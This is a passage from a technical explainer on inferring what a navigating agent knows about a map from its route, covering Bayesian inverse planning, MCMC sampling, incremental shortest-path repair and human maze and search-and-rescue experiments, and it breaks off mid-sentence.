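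An observer who assumes perfect planning would mistake an agent's failure to recall the block in the alley for ignorance of it. Suppose that one in ten agents that know about the block don't think of it when they set out, and behave as if the alley were open. An agent that knows about the block then enters the alley with probability 0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 0.953 = 0.097. If the other hypotheses are unchanged, the posterior probability that an agent seen entering the alley knows about the block rises from 0.0015 to 0.055. That is still low, but it is about 37 times as high, entirely because we assumed that agents sometimes fail to recall what they know.

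### Which passages a route is evidence about

Most of a map has no bearing on any one trip. To see how quickly the evidence fades, suppose the agent takes the main road of length 7, and the observer wonders whether it knew about one other open route. From equal priors for "knows" and "unaware":

| Length of the other route | P(main road), if the agent knows the other route | Posterior for "unaware" |
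|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.955 |
| 6 | 0.269 | 0.788 |
| 8 | 0.731 | 0.578 |
| 10 | 0.953 | 0.512 |
| 15 | 0.9997 | 0.5001 |

An agent wouldn't take a route of length 15 even if it knew the route, so we can't tell from the route's absence in the trajectory whether the agent knows it, and the posterior equals the prior. In general, a passage's posterior is exactly its prior if the prior treats passages as independent and the trajectory is equally probable whatever label the passage has.

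The observer can therefore roughly sketch the area a trip can be informative about. A route through some point is at least as long as the straight line from the agent to that point plus the straight line from there to the goal. The points where this sum is below a given limit form an ellipse, with the agent and the goal as its two foci. If they are 4 units apart and the observer ignores routes longer than 10, the ellipse reaches 3 units beyond each of them and about 4.6 units to either side of the line between them. The observer's belief about a passage outside the ellipse stays almost exactly at its prior. The ellipse moves with the agent, so a long wander covers more of the map than a direct walk.

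Passages in plain view can be just as uninformative. If the block were at the mouth of the alley, visible from the start, the agent would know about it before making any choice, and all four starting states would lead to the same K₁ and the same behaviour. A trajectory is evidence about a passage only if, before seeing the passage, the agent made a choice that depended on it.

Even a very informative choice may not show which passage the agent doesn't know. Suppose the alley consists of two passages with a bend between them, and the agent has an independent 50% prior chance of knowing each one. If it takes the main road, the observer can be 98% sure that it didn't know the whole alley, but only 66% sure that it was unaware of the first passage, and likewise for the second. A summary that lists each passage separately would hide how much the observer has learned, so the observer should also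 look at the posterior over combinations of passages.

The independent prior ignores the fact that people who know one back street in a neighbourhood tend to know others. A prior can represent this by including how familiar the agent is with the area. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be a local, who knows any given passage with probability 0.9, or a visitor, who knows it with probability 0.1. When the agent takes the main road instead of the alley, the probability that it is a visitor rises from 0.5 to 0.86. The probability that it is unaware of a courtyard on the far side of the neighbourhood then rises from 0.5 to 0.79, although no sensible route went near the courtyard. All of that increase comes from the assumption about locals and visitors, and the trajectory contains nothing that would correct this assumption if it is wrong.

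An observer who can question an agent about many goals can learn far more about what it knows than one who watches a single trip. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that if an agent does almost as well as possible over a general range of goals, an observer can approximately reconstruct its environment by querying it, without examining the agent's internal workings. This extends an earlier theorem, which covered only deterministic agents that see their whole environment, to agents that act partly at random and see only part of it. The theorem doesn't apply to a walker who is unaware of useful alleys, since such a walker does badly on some goals, but asking questions would still help. The observer could name the two ends of each passage in turn and ask the walker for the best way between them. The walker could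 then answer without making the trip and discovering the passage, although naming places the walker has never heard of would reveal some of the map.

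## How is the posterior computed when there are millions of possible knowledge states?

The observer estimates the posterior from a sample of knowledge states instead of checking them all. The usual way to draw the sample is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which changes the label of one passage at a time and accepts or rejects each change. Successive states differ in only one passage, so a program can reuse most of its route planning.

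A map with 20 passages, each either known to the agent or not, allows 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 knowledge states. With three possible labels per passage there are about 3.5 billion, and with the four labels used earlier (open, blocked, unsure and unaware) about 1.1 trillion. Because the posterior has to add up to 1, Bayes' rule requires the likelihood of the trajectory under every state, and each likelihood requires its own planning run. At 2.5 milliseconds per run, the optimistic planner's speed in Lee and Ornik's test, the runs would take 44 minutes with two labels, 101 days with three and 87 years with four.

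Some trips don't need sampling. If a trip bears on only eight of the 20 passages and the prior treats passages as independent, the observer can check all 2⁸ = 256 states in under a second and leave the other twelve passages at their priors. Yang reduced the Minecraft trajectories to natural decision points, then compared the players' choices there with those of short-sighted rational agents with different amounts of knowledge. This comparison works when the observer has only a few hypotheses about what the agent knows. But on a street network, a long detour can bear on dozens of passages.

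### Changing one passage at a time

The basic MCMC method is Metropolis–Hastings. For knowledge states it works like this:

1. Start from any knowledge state under which the trip is possible.
2. Pick a passage at random and propose a different label for it.
3. Calculate the likelihood of the trajectory under the changed state.
4. Multiply this likelihood by the changed state's prior, and divide by the same product for the current state. If the ratio is 1 or more, accept the change. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio.
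5. Record the state the chain is now in, whether or not it changed, and return to step 2.

Step 4 compares only two states, so the observer never has to add up the products for all the others. If the program proposes some changes more often than their reversals, the ratio needs another factor to correct for this.

In the alley example, where the agent took the main road, the likelihood is 1 for "unaware" and 0.047 for "knows". With equal priors, the chain accepts a proposal to change "unaware" to "knows" 4.7% of the time, and it always accepts the reverse. It stays at "unaware" for about 21 steps on average, moves to "knows" for one step, and returns. Over a long run, it spends 21.1 / 22.1 = 95.5% of its steps at "unaware", which is the posterior from Bayes' rule. If nine in ten people know the alley, the probability of accepting a change to "knows" rises to 0.047 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 0.43, and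 the share of steps at "unaware" falls to 0.70, which again matches Bayes' rule.

On a larger map, the posterior probability that a passage has a given label is estimated by the share of recorded states in which it has that label. The same states show which combinations of labels are common, such as the agent knowing one half of an alley but not the other. With 1,000 independent samples, the standard error of any such share is at most 0.016, whether the map has 10 passages or 100. However, successive states of a chain are not independent and are sometimes strongly correlated.

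### Burn-in and mixing

The first states in a chain depend on where it started. Suppose the observer starts a chain for the 20-passage map by assuming that the agent knows everything. Each step picks one passage at random, so the chain takes 72 steps on average to propose a change to every passage at least once. Observers therefore discard an initial stretch of the chain, called the burn-in.

After the burn-in, the chain still has to move freely among all the plausible states, which statisticians call mixing. It mixes slowly when two passages can substitute for each other in explaining the trip. Suppose the alley ends in two gates side by side, both locked, and the agent can see them only from 3 steps in. It walks in, finds both locked, and goes back to take the main road. It presumably thought that at least one gate was open. Let the prior probability be 0.05 for each gate that the agent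 believes it open, and 0.95 that it believes it locked. The posterior is:

| Which gates the agent believed open | Posterior |
|---|---|
| Left only | 0.476 |
| Right only | 0.476 |
| Both | 0.025 |
| Neither | 0.023 |

A chain that changes one gate at a time can get from "left only" to "right only" only through "both" or "neither". It accepts a move into either of those states about 5% of the time. On a map with 20 passages, it picks one of these two gates once in ten steps, so the crossing takes about 400 steps on average. If the observer starts the chain at "left only" and stops it after 100 steps, there is a 60% chance that it never left that state. In that case, the observer would be certain that the agent thought the left gate was open, when the correct probability is 0.50.

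A street grid has many such substitutes, because several routes between two corners often have the same length. One remedy is a proposal that swaps the labels of two passages. The chain would always accept a swap of the two gates here, since both states have the same prior and likelihood. But the program has to look for promising pairs, because a pair chosen at random from 20 passages has only a 1 in 190 chance of being this one. The observer can also run several chains from different starting points and compare them. If they disagree, they have not run long enough. Agreement is weaker evidence that they have, because all the chains may have missed the same states.

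### Repairing distances instead of recomputing them

Calculating the likelihood takes most of the computing time. For every choice the agent made, the program needs the distances to the goal from the neighbouring junctions, measured on the agent's own map. A single search outward from the goal gives all the distances on one map. The proposed state differs from the current one in only one passage, so most of the distances are usually still correct.

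Dynamic graph algorithms exploit this by updating an earlier answer when the graph changes. Roboticists developed several of them for robots that discover obstacles on the way and have to replan quickly. Stentz's D* finds a new shortest path from the robot's current position by changing its earlier search results locally (Koenig and Likhachev, *Fast Replanning for Navigation in Unknown Terrain*). Koenig and Likhachev presented their own algorithm, Lifelong Planning A* (LPA*), in *Incremental A\** (2002). LPA*'s first search is the same as in A*, a standard shortest-path method guided by estimates of the remaining distance. Later searches are much faster because they reuse the unchanged parts of the search tree. In *D\* Lite* (2002), Koenig and Likhachev adapted LPA* to a robot moving through unknown terrain. D* Lite navigates in the same way as D* but is easier to understand and analyse.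 According to IDM Lab's *Fast Replanning*, engineers have used ideas from these algorithms on a Mars rover and on the vehicle that won the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars.

A small map shows how a repair works. The alley runs from the start S to a junction A (length 2) and on to the goal G (length 2). The main road runs from S to B (length 4) and on to G (length 3). A side street leads from B to C (length 2) and then to D (length 1). If the agent knows all these streets, the distances to the goal are 2 from A, 3 from B, 4 from S, 5 from C and 6 from D.

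Now the chain proposes that the agent is unaware of the passage from A to G. For each junction, LPA* keeps a stored distance and a check value. The check value is the shortest distance through any neighbour, calculated from the neighbours' stored distances. Where the two differ, the junction joins a queue, and the program first processes the junction for which the smaller of the two numbers is lowest. If the stored distance is too low, the program sets it to infinity. If it is too high, the program replaces it with the check value. Leaving out the estimates that guide the search, the repair takes four steps:

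| Step | Junction | Stored distance | Check value | New stored distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 6, through S | ∞ |
| 2 | S | 4 | 7, through B | ∞ |
| 3 | S | ∞ | 7, through B | 7 |
| 4 | A | ∞ | 9, through S | 9 |

The check value of 6 in the first step is wrong because it is based on a walk from A to S and back through A, along the passage that the program has just removed. Setting stored distances to infinity clears such circular routes before the program builds new routes.

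With the repaired distances, the agent at S compares 2 + 9 = 11 through A with 4 + 3 = 7 along the main road. With β = 1, the probability that it takes the main road rises from 0.047 to 0.982, so with equal priors the chain accepts the change. The repair did not process B, C or D, and it would still take four steps if a thousand more streets lay beyond D, whereas a new search for all the distances would have to visit all of those streets.

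The saving depends on how many shortest routes use the passage. If the chain had instead removed the passage from B to G, the program would have processed B, C and D twice each. That is six steps, the same number as a new search, which processes six junctions once each. The same procedure also handles changing a label from "open" to "unsure", which lengthens a passage instead of removing it. When the chain rejects a proposal, the program has to restore the old distances, so it helps to save each one before overwriting it.

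A proposed change to a passage's starting label affects only the choices the agent made before seeing that passage, so the program can also keep its results for the rest of the trip.

*What do you know?* combines sample-based Bayesian inference with dynamic graph algorithms to compute the posterior efficiently. The chain and the repair described here are standard versions and may differ in detail from the paper's. The two methods can be combined because the paper's forward model is a shortest-path search. If the agent instead planned exactly for everything it might discover, its plan would not be a shortest path on any one map, and dynamic graph algorithms could not repair it.

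### When the observer can't calculate the likelihood

Metropolis–Hastings can also work with a planner whose choice probabilities are too hard to calculate. *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* uses the algorithm this way for the agent that detours around an imagined wall. The planner finds paths by growing a random tree of possible movements, so the same goal and map can produce a different path each time.

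At each step, the program proposes a new goal and a new imagined wall, then runs the planner to get a new path. The probability of this path is unknown, but it cancels out of the acceptance ratio because it is a factor in both the new state's probability and the probability of proposing that state. The program only has to compare how well the old and new paths fit the observed positions.

In the wall experiment, the program drew a new goal and a new wall position, angle and length from the prior at every step. The researchers ran several independent chains of 1,000 steps each on a synthetic path in which the agent takes the longer way below the real dividing wall. The samples indicated that the agent believed the shorter, upper route was blocked, but exactly how the imagined wall blocked it remained uncertain. The program therefore inferred a false belief about the map directly, though only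 from this one path.

The method takes a lot of computation because each proposal needs a new run of the planner, which in this experiment made ten attempts at a path and refined each for 1,000 rounds. Many of these runs are wasted. In a related test of goal inference, the agent could pass through an unknown waypoint on its way to the goal. The program guessed waypoints at random, and most of the resulting paths didn't fit the observations even when the proposed goal was correct. It took 10 to 30 seconds to produce accurate results. A second version reached similar accuracy in 100 to 300 milliseconds by using a neural network, trained on 10,000 runs of the planner, to propose waypoints near the bend in the observed path.

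A low acceptance rate can therefore have two causes. In the alley, the chain rejects 95% of the proposals to change "unaware" to "knows" because the evidence is against them. In the waypoint test, the chain rejected good goals because they came with bad guesses about the path.

Redrawing everything would also work badly for a map with many passages. Suppose the trip determines the labels of ten passages, and each correct label has a prior probability of one half. Redrawing all ten would get them all right once in 1,024 tries on average, whereas a chain that changes one label at a time can keep the labels it already has right. The neural network would not transfer easily either, because the researchers trained it for one map and one starting point, and an observer of knowledge states has to consider a different map for each state.

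### When the observer wants an answer during the trip

A chain for a complete trajectory has to restart, or at least continue, whenever the agent takes another step, because the new step changes the likelihood of every state. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the Sequential Inverse Plan Search algorithm for this situation. It infers goals, not knowledge, using their model of agents that make partial plans and replan when necessary.

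The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses, called particles, each consisting of a possible goal and a partial plan. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm extends only the plans that have run out or do not cover the current situation. It then gives more weight to particles that predicted the observation well. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the algorithm can copy the heavy ones and drop the light ones. It can also apply Metropolis–Hastings changes, for example by proposing a goal close to the agent's latest position. This can bring back a goal it dropped too early.

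Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared it with a method that tries to work out in advance how a softmax agent would act in every situation, for every goal. The table gives the average computing time per observed step, and how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the trajectory:

| Task | Possible goals | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Planning in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
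| Taxi | 3 | 2.55 s, 67% | 0.16 s, 92% |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 0.86 s, 74% | 154 s, 33% |
| Block Words | 5 | 4.15 s, 91% | 63.6 s, 56% |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 28.0 s, 87% | 1,069 s, 5% |

Planning in advance was faster and more accurate in the taxi task, which has only 125 possible situations. In Doors, Keys & Gems and in Intrusion Detection, it did no better than chance because its calculations had not converged even after 250,000 iterations. A small map is also a good reason to skip sampling when inferring knowledge.

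In a pilot study, eight people judged an agent's goal on ten trajectories. The algorithm's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a version of the baseline that was given in advance the situations that would occur. On one trajectory, the agent collected a key that suggested it wanted the yellow gem, then turned back for another key. People and the algorithm switched to the blue gem, but the baseline continued to favour the yellow one because it assumes random errors at every step and so treated turning back as a plausible slip.

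The reported speeds and accuracies came from ten particles per goal, without the Metropolis–Hastings changes. Ten particles for each knowledge state of a 20-passage map would require more than ten million plans. A smaller set would omit most states from the start, including some that later steps might make more likely. An observer using this algorithm to infer knowledge would therefore probably need the Metropolis–Hastings changes to introduce new states, and these could be slow for the same reasons as the chain in the two-gate example.

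### When the observer sees only part of the route

If the observer sees the agent at only one point, the route is unknown. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for inferring an agent's goal from such a snapshot. An earlier method by Lopez-Brau and colleagues simulated whole trips and discarded those that missed the observed position. On a 7-by-7 grid, it used more than 300,000 simulated trips for each possible goal.

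Chandra and colleagues instead start every sampled path at the observed position, so that no path misses it. They sample one part forwards to the goal and another backwards to a possible starting point. When sampling backwards, the program favours earlier positions from which a rational agent would have moved to the current one, then reweights the path to correct for this. It may stop at random at each backward step, to avoid tracing very long and improbable histories. It can also join the backward path to one it has already simulated from a likely starting point. The techniques come from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera to the light source.

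The new method needs about ten samples per goal, which Chandra and colleagues describe as up to 30,000 times more efficient. That figure partly reflects how many samples the earlier researchers chose to draw. When both methods used ten samples, the new one reduced the average error on the small grid with two entrances from 0.063 to 0.026. An error of 0 means a perfect match with the new method's own estimate from 1,000 samples, and 1 means no overlap. The gain was larger when the task was to infer which word someone was spelling with blocks, where the error fell from 0.985 to 0.358. The model's inferences also correlated strongly with people's judgments in experiments with 200 participants each.

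Chandra and colleagues also applied the method to beliefs, using the example of the student and the food trucks. From a single snapshot of the student beside the wall, heading back towards the Korean truck, their model infers that he has seen the Lebanese truck and likes Mexican food best. Baker and colleagues' model inferred the same from his whole path. If he is heading the other way, Chandra and colleagues' model infers that he probably doesn't yet know what is behind the wall. Chandra and colleagues did not collect human judgments for this example.

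The program still goes through every possible goal, which would be impractical for a million knowledge states. Chandra and colleagues suggest sampling the goals with MCMC instead. The acceptance ratio would use an estimate of each likelihood, which is valid if the estimates are right on average. The neural-network version of the waypoint method relies on the same principle. If a traveller's route has gaps, an observer could run a chain that changes one passage's label at a time, and estimate each likelihood by sampling paths to fill the gaps. The estimates would have to be fairly accurate, however, because very inaccurate ones can make the chain reject most proposals.

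## Do the inferences hold up on human navigation data?

The evidence so far supports these inferences only in part. When experimenters control what people know, people's paths differ in roughly the way planning models predict. Inferring what a particular person knew from a single path has been much less reliable.

### What a test has to show

Researchers can test a method for inferring knowledge in four ways, which run from weak evidence to strong: recovery, calibration, prediction and agreement.

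In a recovery test, the researcher simulates agents with chosen knowledge states, gives the method only their trajectories, and checks whether it recovers those states. The simulated agents obey the forward model exactly, so a failure points to an error in the program or to a map on which routes reveal little about what agents know. The recovery rate therefore depends on the map as well as the method. Suppose the main road has length 7, half of the simulated walkers know an alternative, and the observer calls everyone who takes the main road unaware of it. With β = 1, the observer is right about 98% of the walkers if the alternative has length 4, 63% if it has length 8, and 50% if it has length 15.

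A method is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the inferences to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should be true. Suppose 1,000 people walk past the alley and 900 of them know it. All 100 unaware people take the main road, and so do about 43 of the others. An observer who started from equal priors gives each of these 143 people a probability of 0.955 of being unaware, but only 70% of them are. In simulations, a calibration test can also reveal a chain that has not mixed, such as the one that got stuck on "left only" in the two-gate example. But calibration is not enough, because an observer who ignores the routes and gives everyone a 10% chance of being unaware is also perfectly calibrated.

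To test prediction on real people, the researcher fits several models to some of their movements and compares the probabilities that the models assign to their other movements. The competing models should include one in which everyone knows the whole map but makes mistakes, and one in which people have unusual preferences. The model that predicts best may still be wrong about what people know. For example, an agent that doesn't know about the alley and an agent whose dislike of it is 10 both take the main road almost every time, so predicting ordinary trips can't distinguish them.

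Only agreement compares the inference with the knowledge of real people. The experimenter either controls that knowledge, for example by showing the alley to half of the participants, or measures it, for example by asking them to sketch the map afterwards. This is rarely possible outside the laboratory. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), which presents a model of beliefs, desires and goals, calls for using proxies to validate inferences when researchers cannot access the truth. Even in the laboratory, people forget what they saw and work out things that nobody told them, so a mismatch is not always due to an error in the method.

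### Simulated travellers and an online experiment

*What do you know?* tests its model on simulated data and on human data from an online experiment. According to its abstract, the tests show that the model "effectively captures human navigation under uncertainty" and gives interpretable insights into what people know about their environment. The abstract of Schultheis's thesis describes the same two evaluations.

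Simulated data let researchers test whether the model recovers an agent's true knowledge, because they set that knowledge themselves. For human navigation, the claim is that the model predicts people's movements. The strength of that claim depends on which other models it outperformed and whether it was fitted to the same movements it predicted. Its inferences about what people knew can be interpretable and still wrong, so they would have to be checked against the participants' actual knowledge. Neither abstract reports that the two matched or mentions calibration.

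An online experiment is a good setting for testing agreement because participants have no prior knowledge of an invented map. The experimenter could show each participant a different part of the map, record one trip, and compare the posterior with the part shown. Scoring every passage would make a good method look poor. If the map has 20 passages and the trip gives evidence about only four, a method that is right about those four 95% of the time and at chance on the other 16 gets 59% of all the labels right, even though no method could do better on the 16. The fairest score would count only the passages that could have affected the route.

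### Did the players know what the beeps meant?

The Minecraft trajectories mentioned earlier provide a test of agreement, though for knowledge of a signal rather than of passages. *Inferring Knowledge from Behavior in Search-and-rescue Tasks* (Yang, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the paths of 54 players who each spent ten minutes searching a collapsed office building for victims, all of whom were in rooms. Treating a yellow victim took 15 seconds and earned 30 points, while a green victim took 7.5 seconds and earned 10.

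Every player carried a device that, at the entrance to a room, beeped twice if there was at least one yellow victim inside, beeped once if there were only green ones, and stayed silent if the room was empty. The experimenters told 18 players what the beeps meant but did not tell the other 36.

A continuous path through a building offers far too many alternatives to plan over, so Yang and colleagues replaced the floor plan with a graph whose nodes are rooms. They kept only the moments when the player left a room. At each of these, the player decides only which room to enter next. A room's value is roughly the points the player can expect there, divided by the time needed to walk to it and treat the victims.

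They then compared each decision with the choices of two rational agents. Both agents know everything the player has found out so far, but only one can interpret the beeps. Both consider only the next room, not a tour of several. Each agent assigns a probability to every room by softmax choice with β = 5. Multiplying the probabilities of the rooms the player chose gives the likelihood of the path under that agent. Yang and colleagues set the prior from the relative sizes of the two groups, at one third for "informed" and two thirds for "uninformed".

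An invented decision shows how the comparison works. Let two beeps always mean one yellow victim and one beep one green victim. The player has heard two beeps at one door and one beep at another, and both rooms are 5 seconds away. The yellow room is worth 30 / (5 + 15) = 1.5 points per second, and the green room 10 / (5 + 7.5) = 0.8. The informed agent enters the yellow room with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−5 × (1.5 − 0.8))) = 0.97.

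The uninformed agent has no reason to prefer either room, so it enters each with probability 0.5. An informed player is only 1.9 times as likely as an uninformed one to enter the yellow room, whereas an uninformed player is 17 times as likely as an informed one to enter the green room. After one visit to the yellow room, the posterior probability that a player is informed is 0.49, because informed players were the minority to begin with. A second choice of the same kind raises it to 0.65.

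The method did better than a coin toss on the real paths in both groups. Yang and colleagues report that Fisher's exact test, which measures whether such a result could easily arise by chance, gave an odds ratio of 3.98 and p = 0.04. The paths apparently contained some information about what the players knew.

Whether the method is useful depends on what the observer needs. Always answering "uninformed" would have been right about one more player than the method was, but it would have missed every informed player. Its average success rate over the two groups is therefore 50%, compared with 67% for the method. The method would help someone looking for informed players only a little, since it was right about 13 of the 27 players it classed as informed and 22 of the 27 it classed as uninformed.

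These figures may also point to a calibration problem. An observer with the right prior and likelihoods should, on average, do at least as well as one who always names the larger group, because the evidence changes the answer only when it outweighs the prior. The prior here matched the group sizes exactly, so either the method was a little unlucky, which is quite possible with 54 players, or its likelihoods overstated the evidence from some paths.

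Yang and colleagues also found that some players entered many low-value rooms, while others entered fewer rooms of high value. An uninformed player who explored carefully looked inefficient when judged against the agent that understood the beeps, but efficient when judged against the agent that did not. Using only the first agent as the standard would therefore mistake the player's lack of knowledge for carelessness.

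The two groups may have differed in more than their understanding of the beeps. *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara, 2021) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with three groups of players. The first group knew neither what the beeps meant nor how the two kinds of victim differed in points and treatment time. The second knew about the points and times but not the beeps, and the third knew both. If the 36 uninformed players came from the first two groups, some had no reason to prefer yellow victims even if they guessed what the beeps meant. The method would then have succeeded partly by detecting ignorance of the scoring, although neither of its two agents represents that ignorance.

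### Pauses and distance

Reducing a path to room choices discards what happens between rooms, including hesitation. Krzysiak and Butail (2024) inferred knowledge from this kind of detail in *Human prior knowledge estimation from movement cues*. Their participants searched for a target by driving a robot from a control room, where they saw only its camera feed. The experimenters varied what participants knew about the target's location and the environment.

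The robot's speed, turn rate, distance moved and time spent still varied with what the driver knew. Distance moved and time spent still, measured over 15 or 30 seconds, separated the conditions best. Krzysiak and Butail used these two measures to infer the driver's knowledge without a model of how the driver plans.

They also simulated a second robot that used the cues to decide how much to search on its own and how much to assist the human-driven one. The team beat the lone human more often with this robot than with one that followed a fixed strategy. But the average time to find the target was similar for all the information-based strategies, and adding a third robot reduced the gain.

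A planning model should outperform simple cues like these before researchers trust what it infers about beliefs. In the food-truck experiment, a rule based on movement alone matched people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did. But to use cues, researchers need examples from people whose knowledge has already been established, and a long pause can suggest that a driver is lost but not which passage the driver doesn't know about.

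### How complex does the model have to be?

Pöppel and Kopp (2018), in *Satisficing Models of Bayesian Theory of Mind*, tested knowledge of the layout itself. They recruited 122 people online and recorded 687 completed trips through six mazes, each 20 by 13 squares. No participant saw the same maze twice, and each met three conditions:

- **Full knowledge.** The participant saw the whole maze and one exit to reach.
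- **Goals hidden.** The participant saw the whole maze and four identical exits, and had to reach the one of a given colour. An exit showed its colour only once it was in the participant's line of sight.
- **Layout hidden.** The participant saw the exit to reach, but only those parts of the maze within three squares.

The observer in the models sees the whole maze but doesn't know which exit the participant wants. Three simple models each assume one of the conditions. For the hidden layout, a fully general model would need a probability for every arrangement of walls, and 260 squares allow about 1.85 × 10⁷⁸ arrangements. Pöppel and Kopp instead assume that people plan optimistically, treating every square they haven't seen as open. A full model allows for uncertainty about both goals and layout, but it includes only two possible beliefs about the layout. Either the person knows the whole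 maze, or they treat all unseen squares as open.

The fifth model switches between the simple ones. It starts by assuming that the person knows everything and adds up the surprise of each move, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that move. When the total passes a threshold of 20, it compares the three simple models and adopts the one with the lowest surprise. It then raises the threshold by half to avoid switching back and forth.

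The table shows the average surprise over a whole trip, where lower is better. With natural logarithms, a difference of 1 means one model made the path about 2.7 times as probable as the other. The last column shows the computing time per move, relative to the fastest model.

| Model | Full knowledge | Goals hidden | Layout hidden | All trips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes full knowledge | 13.8 | 75.4 | 54.6 | 47.8 | 1 |
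| Assumes goals hidden | 33.0 | 50.9 | 63.3 | 49.0 | 5 |
| Assumes layout hidden | 22.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 45.6 | 24 |
| Full model | 29.1 | 48.9 | 53.1 | 43.7 | 553 |
| Switching model | 13.1 | 48.8 | 40.9 | 34.2 | 26 |

In each condition, the simple model with the right assumption had the lowest surprise of the three. This is good evidence that people's paths reflect what the experimenters let them see, and that optimism is a reasonable first description of how people move through a maze they don't know. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because surprise varied a lot between trips. When the layout was hidden, the matching model's surprise averaged 42, with a standard deviation of 66.

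The comparison isn't a strict test of prediction either, because Pöppel and Kopp chose β = 1.5 by trying the models on samples from all three conditions and set the threshold using part of the full-knowledge data. They report that the results hardly changed across a range of thresholds.

The full model did worse than the matching simple model in two of the three conditions. Pöppel and Kopp's suggestion that a complex model may consider too many possibilities can't fully explain this. Suppose an observer gives the three simple models equal prior probabilities and averages their predictions with Bayes' rule. The average assigns every path at least a third of the probability that the best of the three assigns to it, so its surprise exceeds the best model's by at most log 3 = 1.1. By the figures in the table, its surprise would be at most 14.9, 52.0 and 43.4 in the three conditions, or about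 37 over all trips, well below the full model's 43.7.

Considering several kinds of knowledge therefore makes the observer perform only slightly worse if it combines them properly. The full model's drop in performance is probably larger because its formula treats the person's goal, their belief about the goals and their belief about the layout as independent, although a path links them. A person who walks straight to the blue exit probably either wants blue and knows where it is, or wants another colour and wrongly believes it is there. The average over simple models would also give the observer a posterior probability for each kind of knowledge, which the switching model doesn't.

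Computing time wasn't a strong reason to prefer the simple models in these mazes. The fastest model took less than a ten-thousandth of a second per move, but even the full model took only about 0.04 seconds, compared with 0.59 seconds for participants. The difference between models would matter more on a larger map or with more possible beliefs.

Two of the recorded trips show when a route starts to reveal what the participant knows. In one, the layout was hidden and the participant headed straight for the exit until a wall blocked the way. The first 17 moves were also the best ones for someone who knew the maze, so no method could have used them to tell that the participant didn't know it. In the switching model, the assumption about the participant's knowledge changed after the 19th move.

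In the other trip, the participant inspected all four exits to find the right colour. The participant turned away from the first exit at the 34th move, which was already a strong sign that they had not known what was there. But the switching model first switched to the wrong alternative, that the layout was hidden, and only later to the right one.

Some participants took the best possible path, by luck or because the maze left them little choice, even though the experimenters had hidden something from them. For those trips, the switching model kept assuming full knowledge. Pöppel and Kopp point out that this assumption was wrong but fitted the behaviour, and they count such cases among the reasons why the switching model made better predictions than the simple models.

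Human observers also struggle with these recordings. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Egocentric Tendencies in Theory of Mind Reasoning*, asked people who could see all the colours whether the player knew which exit was which. The share answering "no" never exceeded 55%, even after a player had looked at an exit and turned away.

A few simple assumptions about knowledge, then, seem to be enough to predict movement, provided the observer can switch between them. That worked in the mazes because the experimenters created only three kinds of participant, each of whom either knew the whole layout in advance or saw just the squares nearby. Someone who lives in a town knows only some of its passages. On a map with 20 passages, having one simple model for each set of known passages would require more than a million models, so an observer who wants to know which passages the person knows has to search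 through knowledge states again.

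## What goes wrong when people plan differently from the model?

When people plan differently from the forward model, inverse planning can wrongly attribute the effects of a habit or mental shortcut to a gap in what they know. *What do you know?* starts from the idea that uncertainty about the world may explain decisions that look suboptimal. It often does, but if knowledge is the only unknown in the model, a detour with some other cause will also look like ignorance.

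Habit is the simplest case. In the model so far, an agent that knows the alley takes the main road with probability 0.047. Suppose instead that such agents take the main road out of habit 30% of the time and choose by softmax otherwise. The probability becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.047 = 0.333, and with equal priors the posterior for "unaware" falls from 0.955 to 1 / 1.333 = 0.75. An observer who ignores habit is almost sure that an agent on the main road doesn't know the alley, but one in four of the agents who take that road does know it.

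Watching the same agent again may or may not help. It depends on whether everyone follows habit on some trips or some people follow it on all of them:

| Trips by the main road in a row | Posterior for "unaware", ignoring habit | If habit decides 30% of each person's trips | If 30% of people always follow habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.955 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.964 | 0.769 |
| 10 | 1.0000 | 0.99998 | 0.769 |

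In the last case, more data only makes the mistaken observer more confident.

Some evidence suggests that past success influences people's routes in this way. In *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, Muryy and Glennerster (2021) had 14 people explore virtual mazes and then find the shortest way to targets they had seen. Some of the mazes were physically impossible, because the layout changed out of sight as people walked. People could usually find the shortest route even in these mazes, but their choices at junctions depended more on whether a turn had led them to a target before, whereas in the ordinary mazes they depended more on distance. If confusing layouts in general make people rely on past success, habit will be strongest in the places where an observer is most likely to suspect ignorance.

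Habit is one of many ways people depart from the model. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming, 2025) lists others that researchers have proposed, such as dropping unpromising options early and looking only a few steps ahead. Four findings about human planning matter most for inferring what people know about a map.

### Expecting the next block to look like the last

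People make guesses about places they haven't seen. In *Map Induction*, Sharma, Curtis and colleagues (2021) asked people to collect diamonds in unfamiliar 3D environments made of repeated units. The diamonds' positions were predictable from the layout, for example in the same part of every unit, but participants had to discover this themselves.

Sharma and colleagues compared people's exploration with three planners. One treats every unseen square as equally likely to be a wall, an empty space or a reward. The other two generate possible maps of the unseen area by copying, flipping, rotating and joining pieces already seen. One of these plans using only the most likely map, and the other uses the whole range of possible maps. These two planners predicted people's exploration better than the first did. A second experiment favoured the planner that uses the range of maps, since people went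 to look at places that would show which map was right.

This weakens a rule from the alley example, that a single trip by the alley proves the agent knew about it. Imagine a district of similar blocks, each with an alley through the middle, and an agent that walks straight into the alley of a block it may never have visited. Let the prior probability that it knows this alley be 0.1. If it doesn't, let there be an even chance that it expects one anyway, with enough doubt to add an uncertainty cost of 2. It then enters with probability 0.731, compared with 0.953 if it knows the alley. The posterior for "knows" is

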